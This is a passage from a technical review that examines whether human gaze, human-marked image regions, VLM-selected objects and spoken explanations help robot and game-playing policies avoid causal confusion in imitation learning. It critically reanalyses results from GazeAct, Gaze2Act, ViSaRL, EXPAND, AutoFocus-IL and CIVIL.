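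They also tested the trained policy without the crosshair. Success at stacking bowls fell from 72% to 58%, close to the 60% from the gaze loss and well above the 38% without gaze. Training with the crosshair therefore seems to have changed what the policy does even when the crosshair is missing. With 50 trials each, the fall from 36 successes to 29 is at most weak evidence that the policy still benefits from the crosshair.

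Relying on predicted gaze moves part of the original problem into the predictor. In the cup and bowl example, the operator would look at the cup, but the predictor could learn to find the spot beside the bowl. If someone then moves the bowl, the crosshair could land on the empty counter and lead the policy there. The predictor's average error on held-out demonstrations is about 10 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, but those demonstrations resemble the training ones, so the test would not reveal this fault.

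*EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) provides a real example from a robot that learns for itself where to look. The robot sometimes stares at a pencil pouch while handling a marker, apparently because the pouch was always roughly straight ahead in its training data. It usually reached for the right object when looking at it and mostly missed when looking elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have not studied confident errors by their predictor, and their system draws the crosshair however uncertain the prediction is.

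### What gaze adds when catching a ball

In the ball task, the robot has to intercept a ping-pong ball as it rolls across the table. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of five versions of the cue, with 50 trials each:

| Crosshair position | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted human gaze | 52% | 38.5–65.2% |
| Where the ball will be in 0.54 seconds | 38% | 25.9–51.8% |
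| Where the ball is now | 12% | 5.6–23.8% |
| Random | 10% | 4.3–21.4% |
| No crosshair | 14% | 7.0–26.2% |

Marking the ball did not help, although the crosshair was on the ball in 94.5% of the frames the researchers checked, so the policy's difficulty was not in finding the ball. Operators looked ahead to where they would catch it. Their eyes settled near that place 0.95 seconds before the arm began to move, and the ball arrived 0.54 seconds after the arm started.

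A simple program that assumes the ball keeps its speed and direction also helped a good deal. Human gaze scored 14 percentage points higher than this program, but the difference is only seven catches in 50 trials and could be chance.

The two successful cues also give the policy information about motion, which may explain much of the result. The policy receives one frame from each camera, and a single frame cannot show which way a ball is rolling. The gaze predictor receives three frames, and the extrapolation program follows the ball over time. Marking the ball's current position adds no information about motion. AGIL's predicted gaze, like the two successful cues, did add it. Giving π0 the last three frames without a crosshair would show how much of the gain comes from gaze.

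Operators also looked ahead when the targets were stationary. When clearing the table, they typically looked at the next object 1.7 seconds before the gripper closed on it, and at where they would put it down 0.9 seconds before the gripper opened. Gaze thus gives the policy information about the current and next steps of the task that the single written instruction does not.

### Choosing a target by looking at it

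*Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses gaze to let a person show which object they want while the robot is working. The person wears Meta Aria glasses, which record gaze and a first-person view, and says a keyword to select the object they are looking at. The system then finds that object in the robot's camera view by comparing visual features, outlines it on the image and tracks it, so the person can look away.

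The equipment requirements are the opposite of GazeAct's. Someone has to wear the glasses when the trained robot is used, but the demonstrations don't require an eye tracker because annotators marked the targets on the recorded videos afterwards.

Over 15 tasks with 50 trials each, Gaze2Act succeeded 83.5% of the time. The ordinary policy it builds on succeeded 23.2% of the time when given specific written instructions, and the better of two methods that find the target from written instructions succeeded 41.5% of the time. The ordinary policy reached for the right object in only 33.6% of trials, about what random choice among two or three similar objects would give, while Gaze2Act did so in 93.0%.

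Changing the target while the robot was moving was harder. Gaze2Act succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 4 and 5 for the two methods that used language. Zuo and colleagues note that people's eyes may drift or explore, so a glance does not always indicate what they want. The voice command reduces this problem because the system uses gaze only at the moment the person asks it to.

The person supplies the target each time, so the policy has less to infer. This is useful for a robot that works alongside someone, but a robot working alone would need another source for the target's outline. These results do not show that gaze helps a policy learn the right reasons for the demonstrator's actions.

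### Better success or less confusion

All of these methods raised success rates, but as with the Atari methods, the gains could reflect better skills in general. No experiment planted a cue that accompanied the operator's actions and then changed it. The closest evidence comes from tests that changed the scene after training. The drops below are fractions of each policy's own success rate, calculated from the published results.

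| Change to the scene | No gaze | With gaze | Drop, no gaze | Drop, gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GazeAct: moved or altered objects, or distractors | 55.8 → 40.3% | 66.8 → 50.3% | 28% | 25% |
| Gaze Prompts: new distractors | 38 → 40% | 72 → 68% | −5% | 6% |
| Gaze Prompts: green backdrop removed | 38 → 22% | 72 → 66% | 42% | 8% |
| Gaze-Regularized VLA: different lighting | 87.3 → 80.7% | 95.1 → 90.5% | 8% | 5% |

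GazeAct provides the largest test, with 900 changed and 900 unchanged trials for each policy. Gaze raised success by 11.0 points in the unchanged scenes and 10.0 points in the changed ones. The drop was only 3 percentage points smaller with gaze, with a standard error of about 5. The drop was smaller with gaze in 12 of the 18 tasks and larger in six, a split that could also be due to chance. Gaze clearly improved the policy's performance on these tasks, but there is little evidence that it made the policy less dependent on misleading cues.

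The trials also mix several kinds of change. Moving a cup tests whether the robot can reach a new place, while adding an unfamiliar object tests whether it can ignore something irrelevant. Pani and colleagues do not report these results separately, so the average could hide a benefit against distractors.

In Gaze Prompts, unfamiliar distractors had almost no effect on either policy, so that test can't show whether gaze protects against them. Removing the green backdrop is a more informative test, because every demonstration had one and a policy might have come to depend on it. Without the backdrop, the policy trained without gaze fell from 19 successes to 11, and the policy with gaze fell from 36 to 33. The smaller drop is consistent with gaze making the policy more robust, but the numbers are too small to establish that.

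The lighting result suggests that the gaze loss made the policy slightly more tolerant of degraded images. But a change in lighting affects the relevant objects along with everything else, so the result provides little evidence about causal confusion. The gaze in that test was also synthetic. *ActGaze* (2026), which trains a robot to choose where to look by altering parts of its images, reports a similar difference between clutter and lighting changes. Under clutter, the method succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, compared with 13 without it. Under strong lighting changes, both versions succeeded in 11. A difference of two attempts is only weak evidence that the method helps under clutter.

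### Where operators look depends on the controls

A person who picks up a fork by hand looks at the fork and then at where it should go. Someone moving a robot arm by remote control cannot feel where the gripper is, so they have to keep looking at it. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect and found that it can make gaze data useless or even harmful.

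Eight people moved cutlery with their bare hands, with a handheld robot gripper, with ALOHA's leader arms alone, and with the leader arms controlling a robot. For each attempt, the researchers measured whether gaze was closer on average to the relevant object or to the hand or gripper. Gaze was closer to the object in significantly fewer attempts when people controlled the robot than when they used their bare hands. Eight other people wore headsets, and those who saw the scene from above looked at the object less than those who saw it from their own viewpoint.

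Ishida and colleagues then trained policies to put a fork in a cup, using the same robot demonstrations for every policy but gaze from different groups of people. They trained a gaze predictor on each group's recordings and applied it to the demonstrations. In the training images, they left the area around the predicted gaze point clear and blended the rest with fractal patterns. The finished policies received ordinary camera images.

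There were 16 attempts at picking up the fork and 16 at placing it, both with and without distracting objects on the table. Adding the two stages together gives these successes out of 32:

| Source of gaze | No distractors | Distractors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 22 | 9 | 59% |
| Bare hands | 28 | 24 | 14% |
| Handheld gripper | 17 | 15 | 12% |
| Leader arms alone | 16 | 13 | 19% |
| Leader arms and robot | 3 | 3 | 0% |

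Gaze recorded from people using their bare hands raised success and greatly reduced the drop caused by distractors, which makes this the strongest robot result on distractors. But the drop was also small with every other source of gaze, including those that made the policy worse. This is probably because the fractal patterns train the policy to handle a changing background, wherever the clear area is. The quality of the gaze then determines whether the clear area contains what the policy needs for the task. The study has no control that clears a random area of each image, which would have tested this explanation.

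The failure of gaze from the full robot setup seems to conflict with GazeAct, whose operators also used ALOHA. Those operators watched the robot's cameras on a screen rather than the robot itself, which may have changed where they looked. How the policies used gaze probably matters more. When gaze points to the gripper, a policy trained with a weak attention loss can still use other parts of the image, but no policy can recover a fork that the fractal patterns have covered. Ishida and colleagues add that the policy already receives the gripper's position from the robot's joint sensors, so looking at the gripper adds little information.

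Telling people to look at the objects made them do so more often with every device, though in the headset experiment it also increased their workload. It may be easier to record gaze and demonstrations separately. The most useful gaze data in this study came from people who wore eye-tracking glasses and used their own hands instead of a robot.

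## Relevant regions marked by people or by a model

An eye tracker records every glance, including those unrelated to the task, whereas a person who marks regions on a recorded image can choose what to include. They can mark a pedestrian they noticed only from the corner of their eye or several objects in one frame, and leave out an advertisement that caught their attention. Marking requires only a screen and a mouse, and someone other than the demonstrator can do it. But it takes extra time, while an eye tracker records during the demonstration. Marks also show what a person believes is relevant, and people may not know everything that guided their actions.

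### ViSaRL: ten marked frames per task

Liang, Thomason and Bıyık (2024), in *ViSaRL*, kept the work small by having a person mark only ten randomly chosen frames for each robot task. The person clicks on whatever matters for the task, such as a drawer handle and the robot's gripper. The program puts a blurred spot around each click, with a spread of 10 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide. The remaining steps are automatic:

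1. Train a saliency predictor, a network that outputs a map of relevant places, on the marked frames.
2. Use the predictor to make a map for every frame in the dataset.
3. Hide three quarters of the patches in the images and maps, and train an encoder to fill them in from the rest. To do this well, the encoder has to learn how the map relates to the image.
4. Freeze the encoder and train a policy on its output.

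The full method still needs the predictor after training because the encoder requires a map along with each new image. Predicting each map takes about 0.01 seconds.

Liang and colleagues first tested this in simulation, on four robot tasks learned by reinforcement learning. The average success rate was 47% with images alone and 71% with maps used both in training and at run time. (The paper gives the second average as 65%, but its four results average 71%.) Using maps only to train the encoder gave 57%, so about two fifths of the gain did not require a predictor at run time.

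How the map enters the network also matters. With a conventional convolutional network, adding the map as an extra channel raised success from 46% to 58%. Multiplying the image by the map, which darkens everything unmarked, lowered it to 36%.

The test on a physical robot used behavior cloning, with ten demonstrations of each of four tabletop tasks. The robot succeeded in 14 of 40 trials without maps and 27 of 40 with them. This difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance variation between trials. The biggest improvement was in putting an apple in a bowl, from one success in ten to six. The robot attempted two of the tasks only with distracting objects on the table, so the drop in success under confounding is unknown.

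The paper doesn't report annotation time, but clicking on ten frames probably takes a few minutes. Fewer frames might be enough, since a predictor trained on five produced maps that looked much like those of one trained on 30, although its average error was about four times as large. The marks seem to provide information that general image data lacks. A predictor trained on 10,553 ordinary photographs found the robot arm, the most prominent thing in the scene, but missed the drawer handle.

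In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' comparisons on Atari and CARLA, ViSaRL did worse than plain behavior cloning on ordinary screens and routes. Their version used gaze maps instead of clicks, so those results are weak evidence of how well ViSaRL works with deliberately marked regions.

### EXPAND: boxes drawn alongside feedback

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents EXPAND, a method that asks people for marks while a program learns by reinforcement learning. Every few games, a human trainer watches a replay, judges actions as good or bad, and draws boxes around the objects that matter for each decision.

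EXPAND then makes several copies of the image in which everything outside the boxes is blurry, each with a different amount of blur. (As printed, the paper's formula blurs the boxes instead, but the text and its example describe the opposite.) It applies the trainer's judgment to the copies as well as to the original, so one judgment yields several training examples. It also adds a loss for any change that the blurring causes:

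*L* = average over copies *i* and actions *a* of |*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*ᵢ, *a*)|

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the program's estimate of the reward it will collect if it takes action *a* in state *s*, and *s*ᵢ is the *i*th blurred copy. Suppose the program rates "left" at 5 and "right" at 4, and blurring the clouds changes the ratings to 3 and 4. The loss is then (2 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1. The loss is zero only when blurring the unmarked parts leaves every rating unchanged. This is stricter than Biswas and colleagues' triplet loss, which lets a policy keep using an unattended cue as long as it depends more on the attended parts.

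In most tests of EXPAND, a trained program judged the actions and hand-written rules marked the objects, in place of a human trainer. In a simple taxi game and in Pong, EXPAND reached near-optimal play with 35% less experience than methods that used only judgments of actions as good or bad. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than judgments alone.

Guan and colleagues also ran a small study with human trainers on the driving game Enduro, with three training runs per method and at most 30 minutes of interaction per run. Trainers gave an average of 2,405 judgments without boxes and 2,026 with them, a drop of 16%, because drawing boxes added about 0.14 seconds per judgment. The program still learned faster with the boxes.

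The boxes took trainers so little time because an object detector had already outlined the cars and lanes, and trainers only had to deselect the irrelevant ones or fix mistakes. The interface also applied each judgment and its boxes to 1.8 seconds of play. Marking small objects by hand in a cluttered kitchen would take longer.

Other researchers have reduced the task to a yes-or-no question. In *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (2024), a paper on image classification, people see a picture with the network's area of attention highlighted and say whether that area is relevant. Two people judge each picture, and the area counts as relevant only if both say yes.

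### Random regions that helped just as much

Studies of image classification often report that training with marked regions improves accuracy. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024), for example, describes a loss that penalizes a network for using regions that people did not consider relevant. This loss improved the detection of synthetic faces and abnormalities in chest X-rays, and reduced the amount of training data needed. Such results suggest that networks learn which regions are relevant from human annotations, but the extra loss could help for some other reason.

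*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this directly. In visual question answering (VQA), a network answers a question about a picture. Networks often ignore the picture and give the most common answer to that type of question. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this habit by making different answers common in the training and test questions.

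Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points by training networks to rely on regions that people had indicated. Shrestha and colleagues retrained both methods with the wrong regions. Each result is the average test accuracy over five runs:

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant, from human input | 48.2% | 49.1% |
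| Irrelevant (human weights reversed) | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, new in every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not significant. The extra losses seem to have worked by making it harder for the network to fit the training data, including its common answers. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On a related dataset where the common answers stay the same, every version did worse than the original network.

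As a further check, Shrestha and colleagues added to the network's usual training by teaching it to give every possible answer a score of zero on 1% of the questions. This teaches the network nothing about the pictures, but it raised test accuracy to 48.9%. Even when HINT and SCR received the relevant regions, only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on a region that people considered relevant.

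Human-marked regions can still help despite this result. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combines several losses that train a network to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when given only unimportant ones, and to give unimportant regions little weight. Another loss brings the network's ranking of the regions closer to the human ranking. This combination raised accuracy on shifted test data by up to 4.7 points over earlier methods, while random regions gave no such improvement. Whether human-marked regions work better than random ones therefore depends on the loss that uses them.

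More recent evidence comes from Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*. They trained image classifiers with exact outlines of the relevant object and added this term to the loss:

λ × (average attention outside the outline − average attention inside it)

They compared the outlines with rough regions derived from CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. These regions were often fragmented or in the wrong place. Across 18 combinations of network and dataset, the overlap between the network's attention and the true object averaged 61% with the outlines and 5% with the CLIP regions. Average accuracy differed much less, at 88.7% with the outlines and 87.5% with the CLIP regions. In separate runs, the outlines raised accuracy by about three points over ordinary training, so poor regions seem to provide much of the benefit.

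These classifiers were tested on pictures similar to their training pictures, so a misleading background would often still have helped. The outlines might matter more if the backgrounds changed between training and testing. Hundal and colleagues also tried the method with reinforcement learning in four scenarios of the video game Doom. Attention matched the relevant objects much better, but the gain in game score was not significant.

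### The control an imitation study needs

An imitation study that claims a benefit from human marks or gaze should therefore also train the same policy, with the same loss, on wrong regions that match the human ones in number and size. A simple way to get them is to give each frame the map from another, randomly chosen frame. This preserves general habits, such as marking or looking near the center of the image, and removes only the connection between the map and what the frame shows.

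The comparison has to include scores both with and without a confounder, because wrong regions can also reduce the drop between them. Suppose each map covers a tenth of the image and a misleading number sits in one corner. A random region misses the number nine times out of ten, so an attention loss will usually discourage the policy from using it. But the loss will discourage the policy from using the ball just as often. Such a policy might lose little when the number appears because it plays badly in both cases. Something like this may have happened in Ishida and colleagues' experiment, where even harmful gaze data came with a small drop from distractors.

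Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, show how much more robust a robot policy can become without information about which image regions are relevant. They blended unrelated pictures into the training images, then tested the policies with new backgrounds and distractors. With ordinary random cropping, the success rate in simulation fell by 60 percentage points. Blending evenly over the whole image reduced the drop to 24 points, and blending less in the regions the policy relied on reduced it to 14. The even blend provided nearly four fifths of the improvement.

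Neither version uses human marks. The version guided by the policy has a weakness in cases of causal confusion, because if the policy relies on a dashboard light, the method will preserve the light. The even blend is a strong baseline for methods that use human marks, but most studies of gaze or marking have not included a similar one.

ViSaRL only partly tests whether the content of the saliency map matters. When Liang and colleagues replaced the map with a depth image or an image of surface normals, success in the simulated tasks was 42% and 46%, compared with 47% without any extra input. An additional channel is therefore not enough by itself to improve success, but the study does not report results for maps that mark the wrong places. EXPAND's comparison with blurring that ignored the boxes is also only a partial test, because that blurring affected the relevant objects too.

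### AutoFocus-IL: a model chooses the objects

In AutoFocus-IL, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, does the marking. Gong and colleagues designed it for demonstrations that come without gaze data or even a description of the task. This makes relevance ambiguous. A carrot on a kitchen counter matters if the demonstrator is about to pick it up, but not if they are about to dice the tomato next to it. The procedure therefore starts with the whole demonstration:

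1. Give the VLM 25 frames spread over the demonstration. It writes a summary of the task, the setting and possible risks, and lists the objects that could appear.
2. Run an object detector on every frame to find the listed objects, and link each object's positions from one frame to the next.
3. Split the demonstration wherever an object enters or leaves the view. For the first frame of each part, give the VLM the image, the summary, the detected objects and the action the demonstrator took. It selects the objects that were important for that action.
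4. If the VLM reports that an important object is missing, run the detector again with that object added to the list.
5. Draw a blurred spot at the center of each selected object, and add fainter, wider spots for its positions in the previous four frames.

Each step back in time multiplies a spot's height by 0.7 and divides its spread by 0.8. In CARLA, the newest spot has a spread of 15 pixels in an image 320 pixels wide. The oldest is about a quarter as high and has a spread of 37 pixels. GABRIL's gaze maps fade in a similar way, but they also use future frames and usually show one point of interest at a time.

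The loss is

*L* = *L*_BC + λ ‖(1 − *g*) ⊙ *ψ*²‖

where *L*_BC is the usual action-prediction loss, *g* is the map, scaled from 0 to 1, and *ψ* is the activity in the policy's last convolutional layer. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication place by place. Activity at the center of a selected object costs nothing because 1 − *g* is zero there. Activity where *g* is 0.25 costs three quarters of the full amount, and activity far from every selected object costs the full amount.

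GABRIL's loss requires attention to match the map, so it also penalizes a policy for attending too little to an object that a person looked at. AutoFocus-IL only discourages activity outside the selected objects, so the policy can ignore a selected object without penalty. The second approach seems sensible when the map contains several objects and the right action depends on one of them.

However, training could reduce the penalty somewhat without making the policy rely less on a misleading cue. For example, if the network halves all activity in its last convolutional layer and doubles the weights applied to it, the penalty falls to a quarter but the actions stay the same. Gong and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

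After training, the policy needs neither the VLM nor the detector.

### Driving scores with and without the icons

Gong and colleagues trained on the 200 CARLA demonstrations that Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded, and used the gaze data only for the rival methods. They also made a version of the demonstrations in which icons along the top of each image show the previous action. A red circle means braking, and an arrow shows the steering by its direction and the throttle by its thickness. Each score below is out of 100 and averaged over 20 runs. The drops are calculated from the unrounded scores.

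| Method | Seen routes | With icons | Drop | Unseen routes | With icons | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 47.8 | 32.8 | 31% | 12.2 | 8.8 | 28% |
| GRIL | 50.1 | 44.3 | 12% | 21.9 | 16.6 | 24% |
| AGIL | 53.9 | 33.9 | 37% | 28.7 | 21.9 | 24% |
| GABRIL | 55.2 | 40.7 | 26% | 19.9 | 19.7 | 1% |
| AutoFocus-IL | 62.4 | 44.7 | 28% | 30.2 | 26.8 | 11% |

AutoFocus-IL has the highest score in all four conditions, although it leads GRIL by only 0.4 points on seen routes with icons. On unseen routes, the icons lowered AutoFocus-IL's score by 11% and GABRIL's by 1%. AutoFocus-IL still scored higher with the icons than GABRIL did without them, so it would be the better choice on those routes.

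The two drops are also too uncertain to tell which is larger. AutoFocus-IL's scores on unseen routes each have a standard error of about 2.8 points, which gives its 11% drop a standard error of about 12 percentage points. If GABRIL's scores were equally uncertain, its 1% drop would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points, because its scores are lower and the same error is a larger share of them. On seen routes, AutoFocus-IL's drop is 28%, give or take 8 percentage points, which is close to the 31% for plain cloning.

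Most of AutoFocus-IL's advantage over cloning was present without the icons. With icons, it scored 1.36 times as much as cloning on seen routes, which is its 1.30-fold advantage without icons multiplied by 1.05 for a smaller drop when icons were added. On unseen routes, it scored 3.03 times as much (2.47 × 1.23). The experiment is therefore better evidence that the maps help with learning to drive from 200 demonstrations than that they prevent causal confusion.

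The paper's headline gain over cloning, 104%, matches the average of the percentage gains in the four conditions. The unseen routes dominate that average because cloning scored so little there. The average score itself rose from 25.4 to 41.0, or by 61%. (The text also puts the lead over the best rival at more than 2.2 points on seen routes and 1.7 on unseen ones, but the plotted scores give 7.1 and 1.5.)

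Results for the rival methods vary a lot between studies. GABRIL combined with gaze-modulated dropout scored 56.5 on seen routes in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' test but 42.3 in the AutoFocus-IL study, although both used the same demonstrations. This 14-point difference is twice AutoFocus-IL's lead over GABRIL on those routes.

When Gong and colleagues drew spots only for the current frame, without the previous four, the average score fell from 41.0 to 28.3, which is 2.9 points above plain cloning and below GABRIL's average of 33.9. The VLM's choice of objects therefore helped little until the maps also included the objects' recent positions. The older spots may compensate for frames in which the detector missed an object, or their greater width may leave the policy more context. The study did not test maps built the same way around randomly chosen objects, which would show how much the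 VLM's choice contributes.

Performance also rose as the loss covered more of the frames, until it leveled off at around 75% of them. A person could not easily mark that many frames by hand, so anyone replacing the VLM with human marks would need a predictor like ViSaRL's to mark the rest.

### Robot trials with distractors

The difference is larger in the robot results. Gong and colleagues trained a robot arm on two tasks, with and without irrelevant objects in the background. Each of the four versions had its own 100 demonstrations and ten test trials.

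| Task | Plain cloning | AutoFocus-IL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a carrot | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Lift a carrot, distractors | 1/10 | 7/10 |
| Pull a pot | 2/10 | 8/10 |
| Pull a pot, distractors | 0/10 | 6/10 |

With the tasks combined, behavior cloning succeeded in 7 of 20 trials without distractors and 1 of 20 with them. AutoFocus-IL succeeded in 15 without distractors and 13 with them. Even with so few trials, the difference between 13 successes and 1 with distractors present is very unlikely to be due to chance.

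The distractors clutter the scene, but unlike the icons in CARLA, they aren't tied to particular actions in the paper's description. The trials therefore show that the method helps a policy learn in a cluttered scene, but they provide weaker evidence about cues that predict the action. The trials also didn't compare the method with gaze, hand-marked regions or random regions. A comparison with the even blending that worked well for Zhuang and colleagues would be especially useful, since blending also requires no human marks.

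### When a model can stand in for the person

A VLM can mark relevant regions in place of people when almost anyone who watched the demonstration would mark the same ones. Most people would agree that a driver brakes for a pedestrian in the road and that a robot lifting a carrot needs to find it. Biswas and colleagues' artificial gaze worked for the same reason: a short list of important road objects captures much of what drivers' gaze has in common. In such cases, a model saves the cost of an eye tracker and can cover every frame.

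The model can still get these shared judgments wrong. AutoFocus-IL queries the VLM about relevance only when an object enters or leaves the view. If a pedestrian is on the sidewalk at that moment and then steps into the road, the map may continue to leave them out. The object detector also failed to recognize the robot's gripper, so Gong and colleagues trained another detector for it. Because the VLM is given the demonstrator's action, it may select an object that would plausibly explain the action but had no influence on it.

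Personal preferences are harder to infer. Suppose two people teach a robot to put a mug on a desk, and both always put it to the right of the keyboard, away from papers on the left. One is right-handed and wants the mug within reach, while the other is worried about spills. If their demonstrations look the same, a VLM that receives only the images and actions has no basis for giving them different maps. The difference matters once someone moves the papers to the right, because the right-handed person still wants the mug there and the other person doesn't.

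A more capable VLM might guess better which reason is more common, but it would have to make the same guess for both people. Either person could indicate their reason by marking the keyboard or the papers in a few frames. They could also add a sentence to the task summary that AutoFocus-IL gives the VLM. The VLM would then save them from marking frames, but the information about what matters would still come from a person.

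## CIVIL: markers and spoken descriptions during robot teaching

Teachers can explain their reasons while they demonstrate a task, so nobody has to mark recorded images or guess at those reasons later. Dai and colleagues built CIVIL (Causal and Intuitive Visual Imitation Learning) on this idea. The teacher sticks small printed markers on some of the objects that matter and names others aloud while operating the robot. Explaining takes time that could be used for more demonstrations, so the researchers also compared the two uses of that time.

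### From markers and words to features

The markers are plastic cubes 2 cm wide, with a black-and-white pattern on five faces and reusable adhesive on the sixth. A camera can recognize the pattern and work out where the marker is, so the robot records the position of a marked cup throughout the demonstration. A marker can't show whether a light is on, so the teacher gives information like this in speech, for example by saying "look at the light on the coffee machine". One program transcribes the speech, and another finds the named objects in the video and draws a box around each. Marked objects also get boxes.

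After the demonstrations, the teacher removes the markers, and a program paints over them in the recorded images so that the robot does not learn to look for them. Training then has two phases. The first uses the teacher's information:

1. Black out everything outside the boxes.
2. Train an encoder network to turn the masked image into a short list of features. Some of these features have to match the recorded marker positions, while the rest are free.
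3. At the same time, train a policy to predict the teacher's actions from the features. The free features come to represent whatever else in the boxes helps with this, such as whether the light is on.

In the second phase, the encoder and policy stay fixed. A new network *c* receives the original image *y* and learns to output the features that the encoder *f* produced from the masked image *y′*. (Both also receive the robot's own state, omitted here.) Its loss is

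Σ ‖*f*(*y′*) − *c*(*y*)‖²

When the robot works alone, *c* takes the encoder's place. The robot then needs no markers, speech or object-finding program.

Like a gaze predictor, *c* can bring back the original problem. In one robot task, the teacher presses a red button that always has a yellow cup behind it. Masking hides the cup in the first phase, but *c* receives the whole image and can infer the button's position from the cup. Dai and colleagues expect *c* to concentrate on the regions the teacher indicated, but the loss does not require this.

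Scenes in which the button and cup are apart would solve the problem, and CIVIL has a way to collect them with little effort. The teacher rearranges the objects and records an image with the boxes and marker positions, without demonstrating the task. Dai and colleagues call this play data and treat it as optional, but it may be essential when two objects always appear together in the demonstrations.

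### Simulated tasks

The researchers first tested CIVIL in CALVIN, a simulated workbench with a robot arm, colored blocks, a drawer, a sliding door and a light bulb. There were three tasks:

- **Picking:** lift a red block.
- **Sliding:** open the drawer if the bulb is on, or move the door if it is off.
- **Stacking:** put the red block on a blue block if the bulb is on, or on a pink one if it is off.

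Simulated experiments compared CIVIL with plain behavior cloning and four other methods, using datasets of 10 to 120 demonstrations. Each method was trained ten times on each dataset size, and every policy was tested on 100 random arrangements. The simulator supplied perfect object positions and bounding boxes in place of real markers and speech.

In the picking demonstrations, the block was always on the left or right side of the table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked it up from the center, while every other method succeeded less than 20% of the time. The difference was smaller at the sides, where CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the others more than 50%.

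However, CIVIL also received as much play data as demonstration data for this task, recorded in random arrangements and labeled with the block's position. If some of those arrangements had the block in the center, CIVIL's second network had already learned to locate it there. Task-VIOLA, a rival method, received a cut-out image of the red block and still failed in the center, so identifying the relevant object was not enough. The labeled positions may explain why CIVIL did better. Giving plain cloning the same labeled scenes, or training CIVIL without them, would have tested this, but Dai and colleagues report neither test.

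CIVIL also did significantly better than every other method at stacking. In sliding, the only task without play data, CIVIL learned from 40 demonstrations and significantly outperformed the four specialized methods, but the paper reports no significant advantage over plain cloning, which did surprisingly well.

None of these tasks had a planted misleading cue, because the irrelevant objects were in random places during both training and testing. The results therefore show that CIVIL learns from fewer demonstrations and handles new positions, but they provide little evidence about causal confusion.

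### Robot tests with misleading companions

The tests on a physical robot arm did include misleading cues. In each task, an irrelevant object accompanied the relevant one throughout training, and the researchers then broke the connection:

| Task | What matters | What went with it in training | Demonstrations | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stir vegetables or scoop meat | Contents of the pan | A tomato can with vegetables, a sauce bottle with meat | 20 | 40 |
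| Press a button | Red button | A yellow cup behind it | 10 | 9 |
| Pick up a cup | Cup | A bowl in front of it | 20 | 16 |
| Pull a bowl to the center | Bowl | An eggplant inside it, a carrot in front | 20 | 24 |

An expert gave the demonstrations, and the researchers trained each method three times. CIVIL succeeded significantly more often than both of the other methods in all four tasks. The cooking task provides the clearest evidence that CIVIL ignored the misleading objects. The pan never moved in that task, so a policy could not fail just because the target was in an unfamiliar place.

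The comparisons leave some doubt about how much CIVIL helps. Task-VIOLA succeeded less than 15% of the time in every task, partly because its object finder, which must keep running after training, lost objects when the gripper touched them. FiLM, which uses the spoken instruction to adjust its visual features, did much better but also needs the instruction at run time. The robot tests did not include plain cloning. They also had no scenes with the misleading objects in their usual places, so the drop in performance when those objects are moved is unknown.

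In the bowl task, masking everything outside the box around the bowl does not remove the eggplant as a cue, because the eggplant is also inside the box. The marker helps because it ties some features to the bowl's position, but the free features can still represent the eggplant. Dai and colleagues found this task the hardest for all the methods, and they attribute the difficulty to its two stages, reaching the bowl and moving it.

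### Five minutes to teach

Ten university students then taught the robot to pick up a cup and put it under a coffee machine. They watched a video of an expert and practiced with the joystick for five minutes while the researchers told them how to use the markers and what to say. Each student then taught for two five-minute rounds, one with markers and speech and one without. Half the students did the round with markers and speech first. Time spent placing markers and recording any play data counted toward each round's five minutes.

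In five minutes, students gave about 11 demonstrations without explanations and about 9 with them. Each demonstration took about 27 seconds without explanations, so giving two fewer means that explaining used up roughly 55 seconds. Placing the markers took less than 15 of those seconds. The paper does not report how the remaining 40 seconds or so were split between play data, speaking and slower demonstrations.

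The researchers pooled the students' recordings and sampled about seven minutes of data for each method:

| | Plain cloning | CIVIL |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations used for training | 15 | 13 |
| Brought the cup to the machine | about 40% | over 77% |
| Failed to pick up the cup | 48% | 15% |

These rates come from 27 attempts per method, across nine test scenes and three training runs, and correspond to about 11 and 21 successful deliveries. The difference is about three standard errors if the attempts were independent, though attempts in the same scene probably were not. The delivery rates also seem to include attempts in which the robot then knocked the cup over, which happened less often with CIVIL.

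The two datasets can be thought of as sharing about six minutes of demonstrating. Plain cloning used the seventh minute for two more demonstrations, while CIVIL used it for explanations, which produced a success rate 37 percentage points higher.

The study did not measure how well plain cloning would have done with only 13 demonstrations, so we can only estimate how much each minute helped. If cloning's success rate rose linearly from zero with the number of demonstrations, it would have reached about 35%. On that assumption, the extra minute of demonstrating added about 5 percentage points, and the minute of explaining added about 42. At the same rate, cloning would need roughly 14 more demonstrations, or six more minutes, to match CIVIL. It would probably need more than that, since additional demonstrations usually help less as their number grows.

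A second minute of explaining would probably add much less than the first. The teacher needs to place the markers only once, however many demonstrations follow, and can then explain more mainly by recording more play data. According to the abstract, CIVIL "reduces the total time required for the robot to learn the task". The study supports this only indirectly, because both methods had the same amount of time and the study measured their success, not the time they needed to reach a given level of success.

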